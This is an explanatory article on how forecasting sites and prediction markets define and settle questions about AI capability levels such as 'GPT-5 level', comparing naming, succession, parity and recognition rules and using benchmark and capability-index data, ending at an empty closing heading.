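# How forecasting platforms settle questions about vaguely defined AI capability levels such as "GPT-5 level"

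## How a forecasting question is written and settled

A forecasting platform is a website where many people estimate the probability of future events and someone later checks the estimates against what happened. Some platforms award points for accuracy. Others are prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability. Both kinds cover subjects such as elections, epidemics and artificial intelligence (AI).

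Each question ends in a resolution, the official decision on how it turned out, which the platform uses to score or pay its forecasters. A question about the price of oil on a given day takes a minute to resolve. Questions about whether an AI system has become "as capable as GPT-4", the model OpenAI released in March 2023, or whether "general AI" has arrived take longer, because no agency publishes a figure for either. Questions about whether or when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability are capability-level questions, and platforms resolve them through the same process as questions about the oil price.

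### The parts of a question

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, a yes-or-no question about 2023, shows most of the parts of a forecasting question. The title states the question, which is whether GPT-5 would reach the general public that year. The background text gives context, in this case the release dates of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and a denial by OpenAI's chief executive that work on GPT-5 had begun. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine how the question resolves. For a "yes", anyone had to be able to use the model, free or by subscription. A model with a different name would count if it was the successor to GPT-4, but an update such as "GPT-4.5" would not. The crowd's last forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release a qualifying model that year.

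RAND named no source for the answer, but many questions do. The *Question Approval Checklist* from Metaculus, one of the larger platforms, requires moderators to ask whether such a question is about the source itself or the fact it reports. A question on when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organization's behaviour. A question on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record "according to NASA" is about the temperature, and NASA is only a convenient source for it. Metaculus assumes the second kind unless the question's author stresses otherwise. It also warns moderators against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as a losing candidate's concession, because people under pressure choose vague ones.

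The last part of a question is its three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date and stops on the close date. The resolution date is when the question's author expects the answer to be known, and it is often only a guess.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises question writers to define every term, work through edge cases, and provide a fallback in case a data source stops publishing. It also tells them to apply a test that Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could report definitively whether the criteria came true. One of the platform's examples of a question that struggles with this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant could watch the AI and still not know how to distinguish such a goal from one its creators did supply.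 Metaculus recommends breaking such a question into narrower ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking about the country's rank by economic output, the dollar's status as a reserve currency, and the ratio of public debt to output.

When the parts of a question conflict, Metaculus follows the criteria, which it compares to a legal contract because forecasters agree to them when they take part. The background text is there for information, and although staff may consult it for a few older questions, it never overrides the criteria. Metaculus does this to be fair to forecasters. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of her own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

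### From opening to score

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened for forecasting the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 and was scheduled to close on May 14, 2026. Forecasters on a question like this spread probability over a range of dates instead of picking a single day, and they can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight.

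Metaculus strongly discourages editing a question after it opens, because a change can spoil forecasts people have already made. Staff may still issue a clarification, typically when the question opened recently, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the added detail wouldn't change the meaning much.

In the end, 1,229 people took part. Their final median forecast was August 14, 2025, with half of the probability between July 30 and September 12 and 2.4% on dates after May 15, 2026. The question resolved to August 7, 2025, a week before the median.

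Metaculus then computed the scores. As it explains in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, they all derive from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred (for dates, the probability density at that point). The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. Metaculus scales it so that an even 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, which works out as

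Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability on the actual outcome. The Peer score is the average gap between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100.

On the GPT-5 question, the community's Peer score was 59.2 and its Baseline score only 7.0. The Baseline score was low for a miss of one week because Metaculus averages scores over the whole scheduled life of a question. Each day counts equally, so the imprecise forecasts of 2023 had the same daily weight as the more precise ones of August 2025. The question also resolved 280 days before its scheduled close, and those days, about a quarter of the total, counted as zeros. Without that rule, forecasters could raise their scores by predicting an early "yes" and backing away from that prediction later.

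A forecaster's score also depends heavily on how the question resolves. Someone who puts 80% on a yes-or-no question scores +68 if it resolves Yes and −132 if it resolves No. At 99%, the scores are +99 and −564. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 80% can expect +28 if she reports 80%, but only +21 if she exaggerates to 90%. To forecast this way, she has to know which event the staff will score. If the criteria allow two readings, she has to forecast both what will happen and which reading the staff will use.

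Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution that turns out to be wrong. Under its *Rules for Competitions*, last modified in June 2025, Metaculus has sole discretion over resolutions, and as a general policy it does not change prizes or placings it has already announced if it later corrects a resolution.

### Who decides, and what is at stake

Only staff administrators can enter a resolution on Metaculus, although for some important questions they let a resolution council, a person or group appointed in advance, decide the outcome. Forecasters compete for scores, rankings and, in tournaments, a share of a prize pool, without betting their own money.

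Manifold is a play-money prediction market where the person who creates a market usually resolves it. This makes it easy to ask about almost anything and lets the rules develop while people trade. The title of Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) excludes July 31, but the criteria underneath allow a release "on or before" that day. On July 11 the creator added that an announcement alone would not be enough and that the public had to be able to use the product. The market resolved NO on August 2. OpenAI had neither announced nor released GPT-5 by then, so neither the inconsistent deadline nor the added rule affected the result. If OpenAI had announced GPT-5 on July 30 and opened access a week later, the July 11 comment would have decided the market. In another creator's Manifold market, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, traders could read in advance that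 the criteria might change "to better match the spirit of the question".

Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade with real money on contracts that have written rules. Kalshi is an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket settles its trades in cryptocurrency. According to Polymarket's *Understanding Resolution Criteria*, some of its contracts can resolve only on a source named in the rules, such as the Federal Register, while broader ones rest on "a consensus of credible reporting". Disputes can go to a vote of token holders. A Polymarket contract of August 2025, which the data site Struct reproduces in *Will GPT-5 be released on August 8?*, drew 359 traders and about $130,000 in volume. Under its rules, an open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted as a release, but a closed beta did not.

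The GPT-5 questions therefore differ on which event counts. The title of one Metaculus question refers to an announcement. The Manifold creator required a usable product, RAND required one that anyone could access, and a release with a waiting list would have satisfied the Polymarket contract. OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on the same day, but with a slower rollout the four conditions could have been met on different dates, and four different probabilities could each have been right.

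### When neither yes nor no will do

Sometimes the person settling a question cannot honestly pick an answer. Metaculus labelled all such questions Ambiguous until April 2023, but now has a second label, Annulled. It uses Ambiguous when the facts are unclear because reports conflict or the information never appears. It uses Annulled when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, because the criteria left a gap or an assumption behind them failed. Metaculus scores neither kind of question.

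Older resolutions do not always fit the current definitions. In Metaculus' *Will Facebook implement a feature to explain their news feed algorithm*, 29 forecasters had put the chance of a launch before 2026 at 52%. Facebook had already introduced such a feature before the question opened, which the question's author had not known. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, but under the current definitions it looks like an annulment, because nobody doubted the facts. In an October 2025 copy of the FAQ, the entry on resolutions sets out the two labels, but the entry on question types still gives Ambiguous as the result when criteria are underspecified. Any count of "ambiguous" resolutions that includes those from before April 2023 mixes unclear facts with flawed questions.

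Some AI questions have ended as Ambiguous, including *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021). Over one summer, 37 people submitted forecasts on it, and none of them received a score.

Manifold's equivalent is N/A, which cancels a market and undoes its trades. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explains that a creator who thinks the event partly happened can instead resolve the market to a probability, such as 75% YES, and traders are paid in proportion. This suits capability questions fairly well, because the accurate answer is often "mostly", but traders have to guess what probability the creator will choose.

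### The letter and the spirit

Juan Gil, who worked on forecasting as an intern at the research organization Rethink Priorities, distinguishes ambiguous wording from a second fault in forecasting questions. Careful drafting does not remove this second fault and may even introduce it.

An ambiguous question, in his sense, allows several readings. He takes as his example a bet from 2016 between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that served its cultured meat free of charge. The two men needed an arbiter, and the arbiter was not certain of the verdict even after giving it. (Gil's adjective and the Metaculus label do not line up. If the facts are plain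 and only the wording is open to dispute, Metaculus would annul.)

A misaligned question is clear but does not track what the asker cares about. Gil gives the example of a market on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which told the exchange that it would make no statement, on grounds of national security. The market therefore resolved negatively. Tradesports defended the outcome by saying that the source was part of the contract and that traders had a duty to know the rules. That defense is hard to fault given the question's wording, but the market price was a poor guide for anyone trying to judge whether North Korea would launch a missile.

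A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a similar case on Kalshi, where many traders lost real money in a market on debt. The participant concludes that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the headline, and adds that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the answer most people would give, over what they agree is a technicality, while the average Manifold market is far too loose.

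Fixing one of these faults can worsen the other. To reduce ambiguity, a question's author replaces an open word with something that can be checked, such as a named source, a threshold or a date. Each replacement is a proxy that may stop matching what it stands for, and this risk grows the longer the question runs, because sources change their methods or cease to exist. High stakes also increase the risk. On a Polymarket question about how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, the count fell, and one trader lost about $15,000. To reduce misalignment, the author can leave the word open and trust an arbiter to apply the spirit of the question, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision. Gil thinks this is a minor problem when the spirit is obvious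 and the arbiter is trustworthy, and a considerable one otherwise.

GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research project on crowd judgement, deliberately leaves some ambiguity in its questions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* argues that a question limited to one or two well-defined scenarios can miss the event if it happens another way. For questions about military operations, the staff prefer plain language that leaves them room to weigh the details afterwards. They generally decline to say in advance how they would settle a hypothetical case, and in serious disputes they may consult outside experts or void the question.

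Questions about capability levels are prone to both faults because ability has many dimensions. A missile launch, by comparison, is a single event, however badly a contract describes it. Suppose a new system writes better programs than GPT-4, answers medical questions about as well, and makes more mistakes when translating Swahili. If it were at least as good at everything, nobody would dispute that it had reached GPT-4's level. With mixed results, the answer depends on how much each skill counts, and there is no agreed weighting and no common unit for adding the skills up. A question that leaves "as capable as GPT-4" undefined is therefore ambiguous, and one that substitutes the score on one test is clear but covers only that test.

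A question about a single skill with an accepted measure can still be hard to settle. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the skill is forecasting and the measure is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. But an AI system's ability also depends on the software people build around it and how long they spend tuning it, and someone has to run the contest. If nobody produced a clear result, the market would resolve to the creator's own probability that an existing system could win after four months of one engineer's work. He promised not to trade in the market.

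## What "GPT-5 level" can mean in a question

People who write capability-level questions usually name a model and add a rule for deciding which later models belong with it. They seldom try to weigh one skill against another. Questions about OpenAI's GPT models use five kinds of rule, which look similar in a headline, but the same model can pass under one and fail under another.

### The developer's label

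The easiest rule to apply lets the company that makes a model decide whether it qualifies. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, a "GPT-5-level model" is one that OpenAI officially places in the GPT-5 family or a later generation such as GPT-6. Whoever resolves the market checks the new model's name in OpenAI's official channels and doesn't have to run tests or compare scores.

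The price is therefore weak evidence about ability. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so traders only had to judge whether the company would give another model a name in the same series before July. One trader asked when OpenAI had last gone more than six months without a release. By May 2026 the market stood at 97%. A small, cheap OpenAI model could have counted if OpenAI had put it in the GPT-5 family, but a Google or Anthropic model that beat GPT-5 on every known test would not have.

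Traders still asked whether GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex, two of OpenAI's programming models, would count. Under the market's wording they should, since both belong to the GPT-5 family by name. But according to the market's notes, the distinction between minor updates such as 5.3 and major new models such as GPT-6 "will be crucial for resolution", although the criteria contain no such distinction. The market was still open in May 2026, months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and by then the missing 3% was unlikely to reflect doubt about OpenAI's plans.

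Other creators specified in their criteria whether these variants counted, and they chose differently. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?*, any new model with "GPT-5" in its official name counted, including one for a specialised domain. That market resolved YES on February 6, 2026, about when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new full-size, frontier model >5.4*, a Codex model did not count, whatever its number, because the creator wanted a general-purpose model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"* requires that OpenAI's staff consistently call the model "GPT-6" and that at least some users have commercial access to it before June 2026.

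In early 2025, before OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, Manifold traders were pricing the name "GPT-5" separately from the fifth generation of OpenAI's models. *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b"* lists several such markets alongside its own. Traders put 87% on OpenAI releasing a language model called GPT-5 this decade, but only 32% on its "fifth major model iteration" having "GPT-5" in its name. The markets' detailed terms may explain part of the gap, but traders clearly did not assume that the fifth generation would carry the name.

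### A successor to GPT-4

If OpenAI had given its next flagship a completely new name, a question that depended only on the name "GPT-5" would have resolved against people who had forecast the model itself correctly. Polymarket guarded against this in its contracts on the release of GPT-5. Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?*, on a site that catalogues Polymarket's contracts, reproduces part of the rules of one from 2025. Under those rules, a model with another name could qualify if it was "recognized as a successor to GPT-4", as GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3. Products with a label like GPT-4.5 did not qualify. The resolver was to check what OpenAI had published first, then a consensus of credible reporting.

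An earlier contract, which expired in September 2024, was worded slightly differently. As reproduced by Orrery, it required the product to follow on from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had followed on from GPT-3, with OpenAI's own communications as the primary source. The later version depends on how people regard the model rather than on a fact about the model itself, and it doesn't specify which people.

Both versions measure progress against the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but don't specify which feature of that step has to recur. One candidate is the amount of training computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had historically increased this amount about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. GPT-5 broke that pattern, and Epoch thinks its final training run probably used less computation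 than GPT-4.5's. By this measure, GPT-5 would not have counted as a successor and would have qualified only under the clause about the name.

Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called "GPT-5". If so, GPT-4.5 was excluded because of the name OpenAI chose for it. If OpenAI had released the same system as GPT-5, the contract would have paid the other side.

A succession rule can also leave much for the resolver to decide. Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, which opened in June 2024, was meant to forecast the price of OpenAI's next big model. Its creator used "gpt-4.5" as a placeholder for any model that OpenAI clearly announced as a more capable new generation, ideally the product of the training run then in progress. "Gpt-5" or "gpt-next" would have worked as well.

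A trader immediately proposed GPT-4o. The creator refused because GPT-4o predated the market and did not clearly beat GPT-4 Turbo on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In September OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Another trader argued that o1 was a natural candidate for the training run in question because it came out three months after the market opened. The creator ruled it out as a retrained GPT-4o rather than a new base model, and admitted that the question should have covered this case. Early in 2025 the creator leaned towards using the price of another reasoning model, o3, guessing that OpenAI had built it from the missing base model. Then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would release GPT-4.5 after all.

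The market resolved on February 27, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The creator's pricing formula gave exactly $100 per million tokens (the word fragments OpenAI bills by), the boundary between two of the answers. At least one trader had bet on the wrong side of that boundary. None of the creator's rulings looks unreasonable, but a forecaster in June 2024 had to predict both those rulings and OpenAI's prices.

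By 2026 Polymarket was applying succession rules to much smaller steps. A contract on GPT-5.6, which Struct reproduces, counted any model recognized as a direct successor to GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.7 would have qualified. A specialised Codex model or a cheaper "Mini" could also qualify, but a new flagship called GPT-6 could not. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, the contract would have resolved No even though a more advanced generation had been released.

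Some question creators leave unclear cases to a vote. The creator of a Manifold market on whether GPT-5 would change traders' views about advanced AI promised to poll the site's users if there were reasonable doubts about whether a release was "GPT-5 with a different name".

### At least as capable as GPT-4

Parity rules drop the new model's name altogether. The reference model supplies the level, and a system from any company can reach it.

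In September 2023, Metaculus asked forecasters whether a large language model at least as capable as the "original GPT-4" would be widely available for download before 2025 (*Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable*, 2023). Large language models, such as GPT-4, learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. The question drew 108 forecasters and resolved Yes on July 23, 2024, with the community forecast at 99%. Another Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, had a 2027 deadline and drew 63 forecasters. It also resolved Yes with the community forecast at 99%.

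The first of these resolved on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone could download, and the release very probably settled it. Meta called it the first "frontier-level" open-source model. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison put it in the "GPT-4+ class" on benchmarks and thought it competitive with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both newer than the original GPT-4.

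To apply a parity rule, a resolver has to find scores for both models, choose which tests matter, and decide how many of them the new model can lose and still qualify. These choices stop affecting the answer when the gap between the models is wide enough. Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?* contains the rules of a real-money market with $315,000 in volume, which required a language model to be "as advanced as GPT-3". That wording is no more precise than the Metaculus titles, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, so only a very weak new OpenAI model would have left room for dispute.

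It is hard to say whether one model is at another's level when the two are close or have different strengths. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. o3-mini scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (79.7% to 71.4%), on a mathematics competition (87.3% to 36.7%), and on one of two programming tests (61.0% to 38.0%). GPT-4.5 scored higher on the other programming test (32.6% to 10.8%) and on questions in many languages (85.1% to 81.1%). Whether o3-mini had reached "GPT-4.5 level" therefore depends on which tests are chosen.

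Several Manifold creators picked them in advance, each in a different way:

- In Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance*, the creator conceded that "better" was "a moving target" and asked for a match or a win on at least three general-purpose benchmarks that were standard at the time. That keeps the list current, but forecasters can't know what will be on it.
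- Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* rests on a single test, AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares models' answers to instructions. The open model had to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate. This fixed the measure but not the reference model, and a trader asked "Which GPT-4?"
- Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* used GPT-4's scores on three named benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B beat two of them, 0.886 to 0.864 and 0.969 to 0.963, although Meta had run the first under different conditions. Meta had not reported the third. The creator set that one aside over fears that its questions had leaked into the training data, took account of the model's higher rating on a public leaderboard, and resolved YES.

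The third creator followed the advice in question-writing guides and specified numbers to three decimal places, but still had to make a judgement when one of the numbers never appeared.

A parity rule may also tie the level to whatever model is best at the time. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) did this for several years in turn. Metaculus resolved 2024 as No and 2025 as Yes, then annulled 2026 before that year began. A model at the frontier in January can fall behind by summer as better models come out, whereas a downloadable model only has to pass a fixed level such as "original GPT-4" once.

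### Recognition by researchers

A question writer can ask whether people who know the field regard one model as better than another, instead of choosing tests. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* combined this criterion with two others. An open-source model had to surpass a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on at least "X" major benchmarks, with a note in brackets that the number would be specified later. There had to be a consensus in the AI research community that the model was better, as shown by papers, independent benchmark reports or "notable industry acknowledgments". The model also had to be verifiably open source, with its "codebase" freely available.

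The creator never filled in X. The criteria also don't specify how many acknowledgments make a consensus, or what happens if papers and industry disagree. After Llama 3.1 405B came out, a supporter of YES could have cited Willison's post, or *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI whose headline put the model ahead of GPT-4 "in key areas". A supporter of NO could have answered that being ahead in key areas doesn't mean being ahead in all areas, and that two commentators don't represent the research community.

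The traders hardly got that far, because they were debating what "codebase" meant. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Meta had published these, along with code for running the model, but many people use the term "open source" only for systems that come with more. One trader pointed out that copyright would prevent any company from ever qualifying if the training data also had to be public, and asked whether the market was just a bet on whether someone would require that. A Manifold moderator, speaking as a trader, thought there was "a pretty strong case for NO". The creator, who could have clarified the question, had stopped responding.

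The price changed as traders argued over how the market should resolve. Early in 2025, after the deadline had passed, the market was at 76%, according to Manifold's list of related markets. Later, a trader offered to buy NO at 35%. Every model that could have qualified was public by then, so these prices mostly reflected guesses about how the market would resolve. It resolved N/A on May 9, 2025, so even traders who had correctly predicted how good open models would become earned nothing.

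The codebase clause caused much of the problem here, and a better-drafted consensus criterion might have worked. One remedy is to name the people who will judge. Metaculus' *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly* (2024) left the choice to members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and resolved to OpenAI. Another is to define recognition numerically. In a 2026 forecast, FutureSearch gave OpenAI roughly a 9% chance of producing a "step change" model by the end of that year, under a rule that required a broad benchmark lead over its rivals for a set period. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of that September, did not qualify. Such a lead also depends on when competitors release their models, so OpenAI could make a large advance and still fail the test because Google made another one a week later.

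### A name, a compute threshold or a poll

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the question on GPT-4's announcement that Metaculus resolved as Ambiguous, combined several rules in a set of Manifold markets about OpenAI's "next major release" after GPT-4. He defined it as the next OpenAI model to meet at least one of three conditions:

1. OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
2. A credible source estimates that OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.)
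3. More than 70% of his Twitter followers consider it the successor to GPT-4, in a poll, "if one is taken".

Each market was about how this model would do on a particular test. A new naming scheme could make the first condition useless, but the other two would still work. However, because the definition says "at least one", a model can qualify by meeting only the easiest condition, and because it says "next", the first model to do so becomes the subject of every market in the set.

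The name test was the one that mattered, because GPT-4.5 became the next major release when OpenAI launched it on February 27, 2025. The compute test probably didn't apply. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's but still under Barnett's threshold. Epoch gives this figure low precision, however, and an error of a factor of 1.6 would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also make Barnett's compute condition partly a test of ability, because a model that scores better receives a higher compute estimate.

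Barnett could choose whether to use the poll. A trader in Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy* thought GPT-4o might have qualified if Barnett had asked his followers whether it was GPT-4's successor, but doubted that this would fit the spirit of the criteria. Another trader had declared the market settled because o1 scored 78.3% on GPQA, the test the market used. But o1 didn't meet the name condition, and no one had shown that it met either of the other two.

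The choice of model affects the markets' outcomes a good deal. The table uses the scores OpenAI published with GPT-4.5 and in *Introducing GPT-5*. SWE-bench measures how many real software problems a model can fix, and OpenAI's figures are for a checked subset called SWE-bench Verified.

| Model treated as the "next major release" | GPQA score | Over 70%? | Over 74%? | SWE-bench Verified score | Over 50%? |
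|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | No | No | 30.7% | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | Yes | No | 38.0% | No |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) | Yes | Yes | 74.9% | Yes |

The criteria for Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* called for the first credible figures from OpenAI on the model's performance. For GPT-4.5, that figure was 71.4%, so the written criteria point to NO. Six months later, a trader wrote that the market should resolve YES "given GPT-5's performance", and on August 28 it did.

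The mistake, if it was one, is easy to understand, because GPT-4.5 did not feel like a major release. OpenAI presented it as a research preview and "not a replacement for GPT‑4o", and Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reported that the company did not consider it a frontier model. Traders in other markets in the set shared this impression. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2*, which was about new mathematical programming puzzles, a trader assessed GPT-5's record on recent puzzles as though GPT-5 were clearly the model in question. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* still traded at 65% after OpenAI had published GPT-4.5's result of 38.0%. That market's criteria specify the first published results and exclude later improvements, so a trader who read them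 closely had good reason to bet on NO, unless she expected the resolver to judge the question by GPT-5.

### GPT-4.5 under all five rules

GPT-4.5 is also a useful test of the other rules, because its name, size and scores support different conclusions about its level. The next table applies each rule's definition of the level to GPT-4.5, ignoring deadlines. It includes two succession rules because they give different answers.

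| Rule | Level it defines | What decides the case | Does GPT-4.5 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's label (Manifold, "GPT-5-level model") | GPT-5 family or a later generation | OpenAI named it GPT-4.5 | No |
| Succession (Polymarket, GPT-5 release) | GPT-5 or a recognized successor to GPT-4 | The contract excludes products with the label GPT-4.5 | No |
| Succession (Manifold, price of "gpt-4.5") | A newer and more capable generation | The creator accepted it as the new base model | Yes |
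| Parity (Metaculus, downloadable model) | The original GPT-4 | 71.4% on GPQA, against 39% for GPT-4 in the benchmark's original study | Yes on ability, but OpenAI did not offer it for download |
| Recognition (Manifold, open-source model) | Better than GPT-4 of November 2023 | The creator never set the number of benchmarks | No answer, and it fails the open-source condition anyway |
| Mixed (Barnett, "next major release") | The next major model after GPT-4 | The name alone is enough | Yes |

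The rules disagree partly because they use different reference models, and GPT-4 is easier to match than GPT-5. If the parity rule used GPT-5 as its reference, its answer would change from Yes to No, because GPT-4.5 trails GPT-5 by 17 points on GPQA and by 37 on SWE-bench Verified. The label rule also gives a No, but it depends on the model's name rather than its scores. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 under the name GPT-5, as Epoch suspects it once meant to, the model would have passed the label rule and both succession rules with the same scores.

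## When the reference model changes

A question about "GPT-5 level" can stay open for years, and what counts as GPT-5 can change in that time because OpenAI keeps releasing new models under that name. Its version numbers also no longer track what many forecasters thought they did. The people who judge a question may expect more of a "GPT-5-level" system once they have used better ones, though there is little evidence for this.

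### How much ability one name covers

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to measure the size of the problem. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general ability. A statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means little by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

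The scores below come from a table that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | Months of progress ahead of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 140.9 | −7 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 145.8 | −3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 7 |
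| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 9 |

The last column follows from a simple rule. If a forecaster can't tell which of two models a question means, the uncertainty this adds to the date is

date uncertainty = gap in score ÷ progress per year.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, reaching a rate of about 15 points a year. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is 11.3 points, so the uncertainty is 11.3 ÷ 15 years, or about nine months. OpenAI released the two models eight and a half months apart. The two figures should be close because each model had the highest score on the index at release. The rule assumes that whatever the question is about improves at the same pace as the best models. A group of developers improving half as fast would need a year and a half to cross the same gap.

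When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If 5 points still match a doubling, the 11-point gap means GPT-5.5 Pro can handle tasks nearly five times as long as GPT-5 can.

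Forecasters often use a name like "GPT-5 level" to ask how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put that lag at four months on average since January, or 8 points, "similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5". The imprecision in the name is therefore larger than the lag it is supposed to measure, at nine months against four, or 11 points against 8. The comparison in months is rougher, because at the rate of 15 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal more than six months, not the four Epoch reported.

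Suppose a question had asked whether an open model would reach GPT-5 level by the end of June 2026, and the resolver had used the mid-2026 table. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.4. That is enough for a Yes if "GPT-5" means the model released in August 2025. If it means GPT-5.5, the current GPT-5 model, the question resolves No, because even the newer GLM-5.2 from Z.ai scored six points too low.

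### What the index leaves out

Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so scores can move even for models whose own results haven't changed. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in the May table, just under GPT-5, and 150.67 in the mid-2026 table, just over it. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in the data Epoch used on September 1. Its 90% interval in the September edition is 159.0 to 164.9, which by the rule above puts it anywhere from 7 to 12 months ahead of GPT-5.

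Comparisons between models can change too. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models lagged by three months and about 7 points, which it likened to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the September data, those two models are only 3 points apart. Either the comparison was loose or the refitting moved them closer together.

The index also gives each model a single score regardless of its reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 has the same ECI at its lowest setting as at its highest, although a user might notice a considerable difference. Highly specialised models can score low despite being very good in their own field. Developers can also tune models for particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively, and if so, the true lag is longer than the index suggests.

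Other measures of the lag give different results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A rival index from the company Artificial Analysis also ranks some models differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4 on that index. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.2 3.5 points below GPT-5.4. Someone settling a question about parity with GPT-5.4 could cite either index in good faith.

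The conversion into months also depends on the period. In Epoch's September analysis, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An 11-point ambiguity in a question about the slower series would equal almost two years of progress.

None of this makes the name unambiguous. The index is too rough to show whether the ambiguity is eight months or ten, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores at least 9 points above GPT-5 in every edition.

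### Which GPT-4?

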